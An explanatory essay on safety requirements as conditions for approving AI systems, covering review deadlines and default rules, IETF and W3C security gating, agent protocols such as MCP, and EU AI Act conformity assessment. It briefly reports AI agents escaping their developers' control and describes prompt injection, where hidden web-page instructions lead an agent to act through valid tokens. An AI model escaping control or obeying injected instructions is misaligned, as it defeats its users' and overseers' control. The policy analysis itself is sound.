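# Mandatory safety requirements as conditions for approval of AI systems

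## What it means to make approval depend on a safety requirement

An approval condition is a safety or security requirement that a technical specification must meet before it advances, or that a product must meet before anyone may sell, release or use it. New medicines and airliners face such conditions, and internet protocols face a weaker form of them. Whether the most capable AI systems should face them, and in what form, is a newer question.

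Whether to make approval of AI systems depend on safety requirements became a pressing question in 2026. In April, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House, which had favoured deregulation, briefly explored government review before release. In June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, without a licensing law behind the order. The article also says that later incidents in which AI agents (software that acts for long stretches without supervision) escaped their developers' control kept attention on the issue.

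A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Because that level keeps changing, it is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train the model. One 2025 bill covers any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, as Biometric Update reports in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. American bills often add a cost or revenue threshold, CSIS notes, while the European Union sets a lower computing threshold and can also designate smaller models directly. Computation is only a rough measure of capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts.

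An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or spend a week trying to get it to explain how to make a nerve agent. A safeguard is a measure that limits harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, or restricting who has access. Some safeguards apply long before public release. For example, OpenAI monitors everything its Astra model does during a task, including its written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend) before more of its own staff may use the model. This evaluation requirement is already an approval condition, although the developer is judging its own model.

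### Who can refuse, and what a refusal does

A standards body writes technical specifications, usually by consensus, but unlike a regulator it usually has no legal power to compel their use. The World Trade Organization's treaty, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, makes a similar distinction between "standards" and "technical regulations". The American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) explains that standards are voluntary and technical regulations are mandatory.

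A standards body can withhold its label by declining to publish a specification as a standard or to certify a product. Engineers may still build the rejected design and shops may still sell it, but they can't use the label and will lose customers who insist on it. If a regulator refuses approval, however, selling the product is unlawful.

In practice, a voluntary safety mark can have nearly the same effect as a legal requirement. If every large retailer stocks only products with the mark, a maker without it can hardly stay in business. A single buyer can have the same effect if it is big enough. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, recommends that US agencies refuse to use any frontier system that has not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. Such a rule would not restrict private sales, but few developers would want to lose the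 government as a customer.

Any approval condition has five parts. The trigger is the event that makes the condition apply, and the requirement is what the product must satisfy. The evidence is whatever counts as showing that the product satisfies the requirement. The decider judges the evidence, and the consequence is what happens if the decider refuses approval or does not respond.

Take an electric kettle. Suppose that a standards body licenses a safety mark to kettle makers, and that the law of the same country also forbids the sale of a new kettle until a regulator has passed it. (Real rules for small appliances are often lighter than this, and in many cases the maker simply declares that its product conforms.)

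| Part | The safety mark | The law on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The maker applies for the mark | The maker wants to sell a new model of kettle |
| Requirement | A kettle left switched on with no water in it must not catch fire | The same |
| Evidence | A report from a laboratory that the standards body accepts | The same report, or the regulator's own test |
| Decider | The standards body | The regulator |
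| Consequence of refusal | No mark, but the maker may sell | No lawful sale |
| Consequence of silence | No mark yet, but the maker may sell | Depends on the default rule |

The kettle, the test and the laboratory report can be identical in both columns. Most of the difference lies in the consequence.

A condition can fail at any of its five parts, even if the others are sound. If the trigger is "a new model of kettle", a maker can swap the heating element in an old model and avoid the test. For AI, the weak parts are often the requirement and the evidence. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on OpenAI's proposal of the same name, Khan (2026) points out that the proposal does not define "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. There is also no agreed way to measure two of the dangers the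 proposal covers: loss of control over a model, and recursive self-improvement, where AI speeds up the development of AI.

### Five strengths of condition

Conditions also differ in how much power they give the decider. From weakest to strongest:

1. Publish a document. The developer has to write something and post it, and may then release. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, works largely this way: Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe its duty on large developers to publish a framework explaining how they plan to mitigate catastrophic risks. A draft federal bill pairs a similar duty with a transparency report, due before or at the moment of release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A reader who finds the document feeble can complain about it in public, but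 can't hold up the release.

2. Notify an authority. The developer tells a named office that the product is coming, perhaps with a technical file attached. The office gains time and information. If it has other powers, such as ordering a recall, it can get ready to use them, but the notice itself stops nothing.

3. Submit to a test with no veto. This is the core of what OpenAI proposes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of the US Department of Commerce that evaluates frontier models, would have to examine the most capable ones before public release. It would look at their capabilities, at how well the safeguards work, and at the risk that remains once the two are put together. It could recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release, and would publish the findings along with its response to them. Khan doubts that this deserves the name of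 a gate, and likens it to a government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure duty attached.

4. Ship unless the authority objects. The authority has a fixed period in which it may refuse. If the period runs out with no answer, the product ships.

5. Wait until the authority approves. Release is unlawful until the authority has said yes. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, comes close to this: an independent evaluation would have to settle whether a model is safe to release before its launch, and a model that failed would stay off the market.

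The American arrangement of June 2026 falls below the bottom of this scale because it sets no condition for release. According to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026), an executive order allows developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release, but expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer that declines to give access can still release its model.

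The scale ranks only consequences, not how much safety each arrangement provides. An authority with full power to refuse approval will refuse almost nothing if its requirement is lax. A rigorous test with public results may well change more models than that, even without a veto.

### The default rule

The fourth and fifth strengths differ only in the default rule, which determines what happens if the decider has not answered by the deadline.

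Suppose a statute gives an examiner 45 days to review each frontier model and the power to refuse it. Developers submit one model every 30 days, and the examiner's only team needs 30 days for a proper review. The team finishes each review just as the next model arrives, so it never misses a deadline. The examiner refuses dangerous models, and the rest ship on day 30. The results would be the same whichever default rule the legislature had picked for missed deadlines.

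If the review team loses a third of its staff, each review takes 45 days. When developers must wait for approval, every model is still reviewed before release, but a queue builds. The first model waits 45 days and each later one waits 15 days longer than the one before it, so the twelfth waits 210 days, or about seven months.

If silence means permission, every model that isn't refused is released by day 45. The team now needs all 45 days for a review, so it can meet a deadline only by starting on the day a model arrives. While it reviews the first model, it misses the start of the second, but it is free in time for the third, and the pattern repeats. Six of the twelve models get a full review and six ship without one. If the team instead took every model in order and dropped each when its deadline passed, it would complete only the first review.

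The same staff cut therefore delays developers by months under one rule and lets half the year's models out unexamined under the other. Khan's central objection to OpenAI's proposal is that it has the permissive default, even though its examiner has no veto. If CAISI runs out of time for lack of people or hardware, the developer may deploy without penalty, so the rule constrains developers least when the examiner is most overloaded. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. One bill before Congress, MeriTalk reports in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, has a 30-day review with a possible 30-day extension, after which a missed deadline still lets the model ship. An extension helps with a temporary backlog but does much less for a permanent one. If the team in the invented case had 30 more days per model and took the models in order, it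 would review the first three on time, but the fourth would need 90 days and have only 75.

It is realistic to assume that the examiner will be understaffed. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and argues for at least $100 million a year. Khan expects trouble even at roughly $100 million, because industry pays experts far better and computing environments cleared for classified work are scarce, as are the experts themselves.

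There is still a serious case for the permissive default, under which silence means approval. If silence means refusal, an authority can block a product by doing nothing, without giving a reason that anyone could contest. Frontier models appear every few months, and Sexton, who wants mandatory review, concedes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. The choice of default depends largely on whether a bad release can be undone. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, although harm may already have happened, but it can't recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. When the risk is catastrophic, approval by silence seems hard to defend unless the examiner is funded first.

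### Control before release and control afterwards

A legislature can also let developers release AI systems without prior approval and rely on liability, where people who are harmed sue the developer, or on penalties, where the government fines the developer for breaking a rule. The developer, who knows the model best, then decides whether to release it, and harmless products aren't delayed by waiting for an examiner.

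Liability works less well for the worst disasters. Khan observes that holding a developer liable after a biological attack or a loss of control does not undo the event. The threat of a lawsuit should make a developer careful in advance, but only up to a point, because no company can pay more than it has. A firm worth $100 billion would lose the same amount from a $100 billion disaster as from one a hundred times larger.

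Many proposals therefore combine the two. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would oblige developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and to engage external evaluators. Governments could block dangerous deployments and impose civil penalties that scale with a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A combined regime must decide how passing the tests affects a developer's liability. Khan notes that compliance might be a safe harbour, which protects the developer from liability, or merely evidence that it took due care. Under a safe harbour, if a careless examiner passes a dangerous model, the model is released and the people it harms lose their claim against the developer.

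### Requiring a design and requiring a result

The kettle rule above requires a result, which is that the kettle must not start a fire when it is on and empty. A legislature could instead have required a design, such as a particular type of cut-off switch. Article 2.8 of the WTO agreement requires governments to base technical regulations on performance rather than design wherever appropriate. A performance requirement leaves makers free to find a cheaper or better switch, or to do without one, but a design requirement is easier to check because an inspector can open the kettle and look.

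California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained a design requirement for AI. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, developers would have had to build a shutdown capability into their models. This was among the bill's most controversial provisions, and CSIS found it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. An inspector could confirm that the shutdown capability exists and works, but that would reveal little about how much harm the model might do before someone shut it down.

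The corresponding performance requirement might be that a model must not give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. This is much closer to what a legislator cares about, but it requires a test. Testing a kettle is easy, since one can switch it on empty and watch what happens. No agreed test exists for loss of control, and without one the decider has little to rely on except opinion. In such areas, a crude design requirement may be the only kind anyone can enforce.

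## Security requirements that a technical specification must meet to advance

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols computers use to exchange data, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes many of the specifications web browsers have to support. Neither standards body has legal power, but both treat a serious security defect as a reason not to publish a specification as a standard.

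### From draft to standard at the IETF

An IETF standard starts as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may post. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a proposed rewrite of the IETF's rules, states that these drafts have no formal status. The IETF removes a draft from its directory after six months if nobody updates it. A working group, open to anyone who joins its mailing list, may adopt the draft and revise it until the group's chairs find rough consensus, which means the group has dealt with the objections even if some members still disagree.

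An area director then takes over. Each area director manages one area of the IETF's work, such as routing or security. The area directors and the IETF chair form the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves standards. The director announces a Last Call, a period of public comment that lasts at least two weeks for a working group's document. Volunteers from the Security Directorate usually read the draft around this time and report to the security area directors. Their report is advisory, but the IESG can hold the draft back.

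If the IESG approves, the draft becomes an RFC (Request for Comments, the IETF's publication series) with the status of Proposed Standard. *Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996; RFC 2026) defined two higher levels. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Crocker, Burger and Housley, 2011; RFC 6410) merged those two into one, called Internet Standard. To reach it, a specification must show at least two independent implementations that work together, wide deployment and a few other signs of maturity, none of which concerns security. So nearly all the security scrutiny happens when a specification enters the track. That seems the right place for it, since companies build products from Proposed Standards and many specifications never advance further.

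### Security that every product must contain

The IETF's main substantive security requirement came from a debate about export controls. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, and at a meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, in April 1995, the IESG asked participants whether standards should support the weaker "export" grade. Schiller (2002), in *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols*, reports an overwhelming consensus for the best security available, regardless of national policies. The document, published as RFC 3365 (BCP 61), made this a rule for all IETF protocols.

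BCP 61 makes strong security mandatory to implement but not mandatory to use. Every conforming product must include the security feature, but users may leave it off.

One complaint came from designers who said that their protocol would run only on closed networks, where nobody could attack it. Schiller replies that such protocols often end up on the open internet, and that by the time anyone notices, it is too late to add protection. The other complaint was that security processing can slow a network down. Operators whose networks really are closed have a fair case for turning it off, and they can do so if every product includes the feature, while everyone else can still use it.

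An optional feature works much less well because protection on a network usually requires both ends to support it. If 70% of products had the feature and buyers paired products at random, both ends would have it in only 49% of pairs. Buyers of the other pairs couldn't switch it on.

Schiller also explains that protocols need different kinds of security. A protocol for opening and closing a building's heating vents may not need secrecy, because few people care who reads its messages. It does need authentication (proof of the sender's identity) and integrity (proof that nobody has altered the message), because it matters a great deal who sends them. The rule therefore does not require every protocol to encrypt its messages.

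BCP 61 doesn't settle whether security must be on by default. Schiller writes in one paragraph of users who disable security and in the next of users who enable it. Many users never change the setting, so a product that ships with security off can satisfy BCP 61 and remain unprotected for as long as it is used.

### What authors have to disclose

The IESG sees mostly written evidence. Every RFC must have a Security Considerations section, and *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552; Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out what it must contain. Authors must list the attacks that are out of scope, with reasons, and those that are in scope, separating the ones the protocol resists from the ones it does not. They must consider at least eavesdropping, replay (recording a valid message and sending it again), the insertion, deletion or modification of messages, and an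 attacker who sits between the two parties. They must also identify possible denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unusable by overloading it. They can't assume that a firewall is present. They should also describe the risk that remains with all protections in place.

Most of the security requirements are duties to disclose. Rescorla and Korver don't require a protocol to withstand every attack, and an author may admit a weakness and explain it. Their one near-absolute requirement is strong authentication. They note that the IESG generally will not approve a standards-track protocol without it, whether it is built in or supplied by an underlying security protocol.

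Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Thou Shalt Discuss Security*, examined 8,437 RFCs to find out whether a compulsory security section changes anything. The first security section, in 1990, was one sentence saying that the memo did not discuss security. The IETF made the section compulsory in October 1993 and issued the detailed guidelines in 2003.

| | Before the 1993 mandate | Between mandate and guidelines | After the 2003 guidelines |
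|---|---|---|---|
| RFCs with a security section | 27% | 94% | 99% |
| Average length of the section | 39 words | 170 words | 324 words |
| Security topics covered, out of ten | 0.09 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The mandate does not fully explain the change in the first row. The share of RFCs with a security section rose from zero to over 90% in the year before the rule appeared, so either RFC writers anticipated the rule or it formalized what they already did. The sections grew longer and covered more topics only afterwards, which is better evidence that the rule had an effect, but the comparison has no control group and the internet was also becoming more dangerous. Whitaker and colleagues also trained a program to find security text elsewhere in each document. It was right 82% of the time on their test set, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 78%, so findings that rely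 on it deserve less weight.

More text about security does not necessarily make a specification more secure. RFC 8342, which describes how network devices store their configuration, includes the required security section, which at 115 words is about average in length. The section states that the design has no security impact, but other researchers later found that the design made a denial-of-service attack possible.

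### The ballot

The IESG votes during a regular conference call. Under its rules (IESG, 2025), a director may choose Yes, No Objection, Discuss, Abstain or Recuse, or defer the decision to the next call. A standards-track document needs at least one Yes, a Yes or No Objection from two-thirds of the directors who have not recused themselves, and no Discuss.

A single Discuss objection stops a document even if everybody else supports it. The objector must post reasons in a public tracker, and normally lifts the objection once the authors publish a draft that fixes the problem. This is common. In June 2026, for example, the IETF's public list *IESG discuss positions* included a proposed standard on versions of network data models that was waiting for its authors to revise it after one objection two days earlier.

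The override rules limit this power. Imagine 14 directors, one of whom recuses herself. Two-thirds of 13 is 8.67, so the document needs nine supporters. It has twelve, and one director enters a Discuss. If the sponsoring director brings the document back to a second call and nobody else has backed the objection, it passes. A single colleague who records support for the Discuss prevents that. The chair can then call an up-or-down vote, in which approval needs two-thirds of the directors and no more than two votes against. One director can thus delay a protocol, two can hold it until the chair forces a vote, and three can send it back to the working group. (If all 13 vote, two votes against leave eleven in favour, so the two-thirds rule matters only when some directors don't vote.)

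A director who registers no position on a proposed standard does not count toward the required two-thirds, so the standard cannot be approved if too many directors stay silent. An informational or experimental document needs only one Yes and no Discuss, so it can be approved even if the other directors register no position.

Directors may object to a document only on certain grounds. *DISCUSS Criteria* (Nottingham, 2023) reproduces the IESG's list of them, which includes "serious security holes" and a missing Security Considerations section. Preferring one sound design over another doesn't qualify, and neither does promising to explain the problem later, so a director, unlike some regulators, can't stall a document without giving a reason. The list does leave a gap. A director may not hold up an extension to force repairs to the older protocol beneath it, so an insecure protocol can keep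 acquiring extensions for as long as nobody volunteers to fix it.

Nottingham wanted the wider IETF to control these criteria. His draft expired, and the IESG still lists its own May 2014 statement as active, so the IESG both judges documents and sets the grounds for refusing them.

RFC 7258, published that same month, shows how a new security concern enters this system. Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig wrote it after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. It classes the covert, large-scale collection of internet traffic as an attack that designers should mitigate where possible. Specification writers must be able to explain how they considered the problem, though they don't need a separate section for it. While the RFC was still a draft, there was a worry that directors might abuse the new text. In the IETF's *conclusion on draft-farrell-perpass*, the IESG replied that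 any director could already raise surveillance in a Discuss, and that a director who wanted to misbehave could do so without the new document.

### HTTP/2 and the browsers

A year later the IETF published HTTP/2, a faster version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. The working group had debated making encryption compulsory but found no consensus for it, so the specification defines both an encrypted and an unencrypted form. The encrypted form requires at least version 1.2 of TLS, the security protocol behind "https" addresses, but a product can conform without encrypting anything.

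The main browser makers supported only the encrypted form of the new protocol. A site that wanted to offer visitors the faster protocol had to obtain a certificate and encrypt its traffic. Encryption therefore became mandatory to use on the public web, a stricter rule than BCP 61 would have imposed. The browser makers did this partly for security and partly because older network equipment often mishandled unfamiliar cleartext traffic, and encryption prevented that equipment from interfering with the new protocol.

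The browser makers also lost little by refusing to support HTTP/2 without encryption. Unencrypted sites still worked over the older HTTP/1.1, so the refusal didn't drive users to other browsers. It also didn't affect traffic that bypassed browsers, and operators still run cleartext HTTP/2 between their own servers inside data centres. The standard itself did not require encryption until HTTP/3 in 2022, which has no cleartext form because the transport protocol under it always encrypts.

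### Review and objection at the W3C

The W3C is a consortium made up mostly of companies, universities and public bodies. A specification there moves from Working Draft to Candidate Recommendation, when the W3C invites developers to build and test it, and then to Recommendation, the finished standard. According to PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates*, the W3C dropped the Proposed Recommendation stage but kept the requirements for becoming a Recommendation.

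The security condition applies before Candidate Recommendation. A working group has to show wide review, meaning that the people the specification would affect had notice and a chance to comment. It also needs horizontal review, in which specialist groups examine every specification for one kind of problem, such as accessibility, privacy or security. For horizontal review, the working group answers a questionnaire about its own design, including what information the feature exposes, for what purpose, and whether it exposes only the minimum it needs. A reviewer who finds a serious problem can mark it as needing resolution. Under the W3C's guide to these transitions, the working group must show that the relevant specialist group has closed every such issue. Since the working group cannot close the issue itself, the label works rather like a Discuss.

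Anyone who still disagrees may file a formal objection. The W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, used to rule on these objections. Now a council drawn mainly from two bodies that the members elect rules on them. Members can appeal a decision, and if 5% of them support the appeal, the whole membership votes.

A vote of that kind decided in 2017 whether Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) would advance. EME is an interface through which a web page asks a browser to play copy-protected video, which a separate component decrypts. The law in the United States and some other countries restricts breaking such protection, so security researchers feared that a company could sue them for reporting a flaw in this component, which hundreds of millions of people had in their browsers.

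The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, proposed a covenant in which members working on EME would promise not to use those laws against people doing legitimate security research. The W3C already requires a similar promise from participants, who must license their patents royalty-free. The EFF first tried to attach the covenant to the renewal of the working group's charter, a natural point because members review charters before a group starts work (W3C, 2023). That attempt failed, and in July 2017 Berners-Lee overruled the remaining objections to EME.

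The EFF appealed. In September, 108 members (58.4%) voted to publish EME as a Recommendation, 57 (30.8%) voted against and 20 (10.8%) abstained. The W3C published it, and the EFF resigned. In outline, the process in W3C (2017) allowed publication if the members' representatives supported it, and it required no more agreement than this vote showed.

The W3C's leaders argued that copy protection would exist with or without them, and that a standard interface was safer for users than the plug-ins it replaced. They had a point that a refusal would have changed little. The big browsers already contained EME and video services already relied on it, so refusing would have removed the W3C's name from the specification but left the software in use. The covenant might have achieved more, because it would have bound companies by their own promise. But the companies that would have had to make that promise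 were W3C members and had a say in whether to require it.

### Protocols for AI agents

An AI agent that books a flight or edits a company's files needs to connect to other software. The most prominent protocol for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It connects an AI application, the client, to a server that offers data or tools. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

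Authorization, the check on whether a client may use a server, has always been optional in the Model Context Protocol. The March 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) recommended a standard method for servers reached over the web and told developers not to use it for programs running on the user's own machine, which take their credentials from the local environment. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, describes the same arrangement in the version dated 28 July 2026.

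The Model Context Protocol has tightened its requirements for those who implement authorization. When a client wants to use a server, it obtains a token, a string that works like a temporary key. If the token doesn't name the server it is meant for, a malicious server that receives it can use it to get into an account elsewhere. In June 2025 the protocol began requiring clients to name the intended server whenever they request a token. The defence works only if the server also checks the name and rejects tokens meant for others. In November the protocol clarified that a server must reject requests from an invalid web origin, which applies to web pages that try to reach servers on a user's machine.

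Although these are requirements, WorkOS reports that developers still widely omit both halves of the token defence, more than a year after the first half became compulsory. The claim needs some caution because WorkOS sells a product in this area and gives no count. It would not be surprising, though, since a server that skips the check works normally until somebody attacks it.

By the IETF's standards, the larger gap is that MCP makes authorization optional. BCP 61 would require every product to include a strong security mechanism, even if its developer believed it would run only in safe environments. If MCP came before the IESG in this form, it would probably draw a Discuss. But a small server that reports the weather doesn't need a login system, and mandatory authorization might have discouraged the hobbyists who made MCP popular. MCP also changes quickly. It had four versions between March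 2025 and July 2026, while Nottingham notes that a single Discuss can take weeks or months to resolve.

Under the project's governance rules, MCP's core maintainers decide on proposals and its lead maintainers can veto them, so either group could block a version that lacks a security feature. According to WorkOS, the lead maintainers published the candidate text for the 2026 version on 21 May and gave developers ten weeks to try it. The changes were substantial, and Jaiswal (2026) warned developers in *MCP 2026-07-28* that details could still change before the final version. A developer who found a security flaw could only report it, because no outside reviewer had the power to stop the release.

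| Part | IETF | W3C | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A working group seeks Proposed Standard status | A working group seeks Candidate Recommendation status | Maintainers prepare a new version |
| Requirement | Strong security in every product, and no serious holes | No open issue that reviewers marked as needing resolution | No fixed minimum |
| Evidence | Security Considerations section, expert reviews | Questionnaire, record of reviews | Written proposals, trial by developers |
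| Decider | IESG | W3C staff, with a council for formal objections | Core maintainers, subject to the lead maintainers' veto |
| Refusal | No standard, but anyone may build it | The same | The change stays out of the official text |
| Silence | Does not count towards approval | A member who does not vote blocks nothing | The existing text stands |

Agent2Agent, which Google announced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, connects agents to each other. Its 2025 specification was stricter than MCP on some points. Production systems had to use encrypted connections, and servers had to authenticate requests by the method they declared. Because a server could declare any method, this rule did not guarantee a rigorous check. Signatures on the "agent card", the file in which an agent describes its identity and abilities, were optional. A steering committee of company representatives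 controls the specification.

Engineers have also brought agent protocols to the IETF, mostly as Internet-Drafts about how an agent proves its identity and shows what its user has allowed it to do. Posting a draft involves no security review, so a company can advertise "an IETF draft" without having met any security requirement. The IESG has power over a draft only if a working group adopts it and takes it to a ballot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, opened an initiative on agent standards in early 2026. NIST can publish guidance and send experts to standards bodies, but it cannot stop a private project from releasing a new version.

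None of these requirements deals with compromised endpoints, and neither do the internet's older rules. Rescorla and Korver tell designers to assume that an attacker controls the network but that the computers at each end are sound, because protecting a protocol after someone has compromised an endpoint is extraordinarily difficult. With an AI agent, the endpoint is the weak part. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them using valid tokens over an encrypted connection, passing every mandatory check. The most helpful safeguard would be a person who can refuse an action before the agent takes it, which MCP's specification recommends but does not require. A requirement would be hard to enforce because nobody at the other end of the connection can see whether a human approved the message.

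### Who supplies the missing force

A standards body controls the text of a specification and the label on it. At the IETF, the label covers only the specification. Because the IETF doesn't inspect products, a manufacturer can leave out a mandatory feature and still print the protocol's name on the box, unless someone else enforces the requirement.

Implementers can enforce a security requirement themselves when there are few of them and they lose little by refusing insecure connections. Browser makers met both conditions with HTTP/2. The companies behind the most popular AI applications might meet the first, and could choose to connect only to MCP servers with proper authorization. But they have less reason to do so. A browser that refused cleartext HTTP/2 still showed the page, while an AI application that refuses a server loses the tool, and its user may try a less strict competitor. The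 companies could remove that worry by refusing jointly or by offering a fallback, such as letting servers without proper authorization supply public information but not touch private files.

Buyers can also impose security requirements by contract. A bank can require authorization even though the MCP specification makes it optional, and the Agentic AI Foundation expects many large organisations to connect MCP to the identity systems they already run. But buyers need a way to check that a product meets their requirements. For encryption, US federal agencies must use cryptographic modules that have been validated against a NIST standard. Agent protocols have no equally established validation scheme, so a buyer mostly has to rely on the seller's claims or pay for its own tests. A large bank can afford to do that, but a dental practice that installs an AI receptionist can't. For buyers like the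 dental practice, a requirement has little effect unless it also applies to the seller, as it can when a European law gives legal weight to a standard.

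## How voluntary standards become conditions of sale in the European Union

European safety standards are voluntary, but selling an unsafe product is unlawful, so a manufacturer who does not follow the standard must find another way to prove that the product is safe. European product law has worked on this principle since 1985. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, extends it to the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

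### From a legal requirement to a CE mark

The law itself contains only essential requirements, which describe in general terms what a product must achieve. EU toy law, for example, prohibits toys for children under three from having parts small enough to choke on, but doesn't specify a size.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks a standards body to supply the detail by sending a standardisation request to CEN, CENELEC (electrical equipment) or ETSI (telecommunications). The national standards bodies that make up CEN and CENELEC appoint experts to a committee, which writes a draft. The draft goes to an enquiry, in which the national bodies vote and anyone may comment, and then normally to a formal vote. EU law calls a European standard written at the Commission's request a harmonised standard. The one for toys, for example, describes a hollow cylinder of a fixed size, and a part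 that fits inside it is too small.

The Commission then checks whether the standard covers the essential requirements. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From then on, a product built to the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard has no such effect before citation, as the Commission stressed in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

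The product next goes through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets its requirements. Manufacturers assess many products themselves, but for riskier ones the law may require a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity and reported to the Commission. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Without the mark, it can't lawfully sell the product in the EU.

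The standard stays voluntary. A toy maker could invent its own choking test and defend it to inspectors, but that would cost money and the inspectors might reject the test. Nearly all toy makers use the standard's test cylinder instead, which costs almost nothing.

### Which AI systems need an outside examiner

The AI Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. This AI is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if that type of product needs outside assessment. The second is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice.

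Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act contain the essential requirements. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must run a risk management process, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, build the system to keep logs, give customers instructions, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The articles set no numerical limits. Under Article 9, the provider must reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", a word the article does not define. Under Article 40, systems that follow harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal are presumed to meet the requirements, so those standards have to supply the specific tests that the articles lack.

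Article 43 settles who checks the result:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, credit, critical infrastructure, policing, migration, courts | The provider alone |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider alone, or a notified body if it prefers |
| Biometrics, if the standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
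| AI in a product such as a medical device | Whoever assesses the product under that product's own law |

A public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page.

A complete set of harmonised standards lets a provider of biometric systems avoid outside examination. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, clarified a similar rule for products. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or the Commission's own specifications, for all the AI requirements. Until such standards or specifications exist, a notified body must assess the product.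 By contrast, a provider of recruitment software assesses itself whether or not any standard exists.

### A recruitment tool from design to CE mark

Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants for employers. The system is probably high-risk, because Annex III lists recruitment. The Act exempts tools that pose no significant risk, such as one that only converts CVs into a common format. The exemption does not cover tools that profile people, and ranking applicants by their personal histories is profiling.

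The company starts with risk management. It tests an early version of the software on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equivalent qualifications, and the software shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The developers find that the model has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down applicants with career breaks. They retrain it, and it then shortlists 290 men and 261 women. A woman's chance of reaching the shortlist is now 90% of a man's. The AI Act sets no minimum for this ratio, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The company has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and record its reasons.

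Checking for ethnic bias is harder because European data protection law restricts the use of data about ethnicity. The Omnibus makes an exception if synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough, but the company must delete the ethnicity data once it has corrected the bias.

The developers then make the software log its operation so that someone can later reconstruct why it rejected a candidate. In the instructions, they tell employers how accurate the software is and where it performs badly. They design the screen so that a recruiter can see the main reasons for a ranking and overrule it. The company also needs a quality management system under Article 17, meaning written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and complaints.

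The assessment consists of three checks. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the essential requirements, and confirms that its design process and post-sale monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, stating "on its sole responsibility" (INNOQ's *Annex VI*, an online copy of the legal text) that the system complies. After that, it applies the CE mark, enters the system in an EU database and starts selling it.

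No one outside the company has had to look at the software so far, but a national market surveillance authority can do so later. It can demand the documentation, order corrections or take the product off the market, and fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Under the presumption of conformity, if the company followed a harmonised standard on data quality, the authority starts by assuming that the data were adequate. Otherwise the company has to defend its own method.

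### The standards that did not arrive

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission sent its first standardisation request in 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and an amended one in 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

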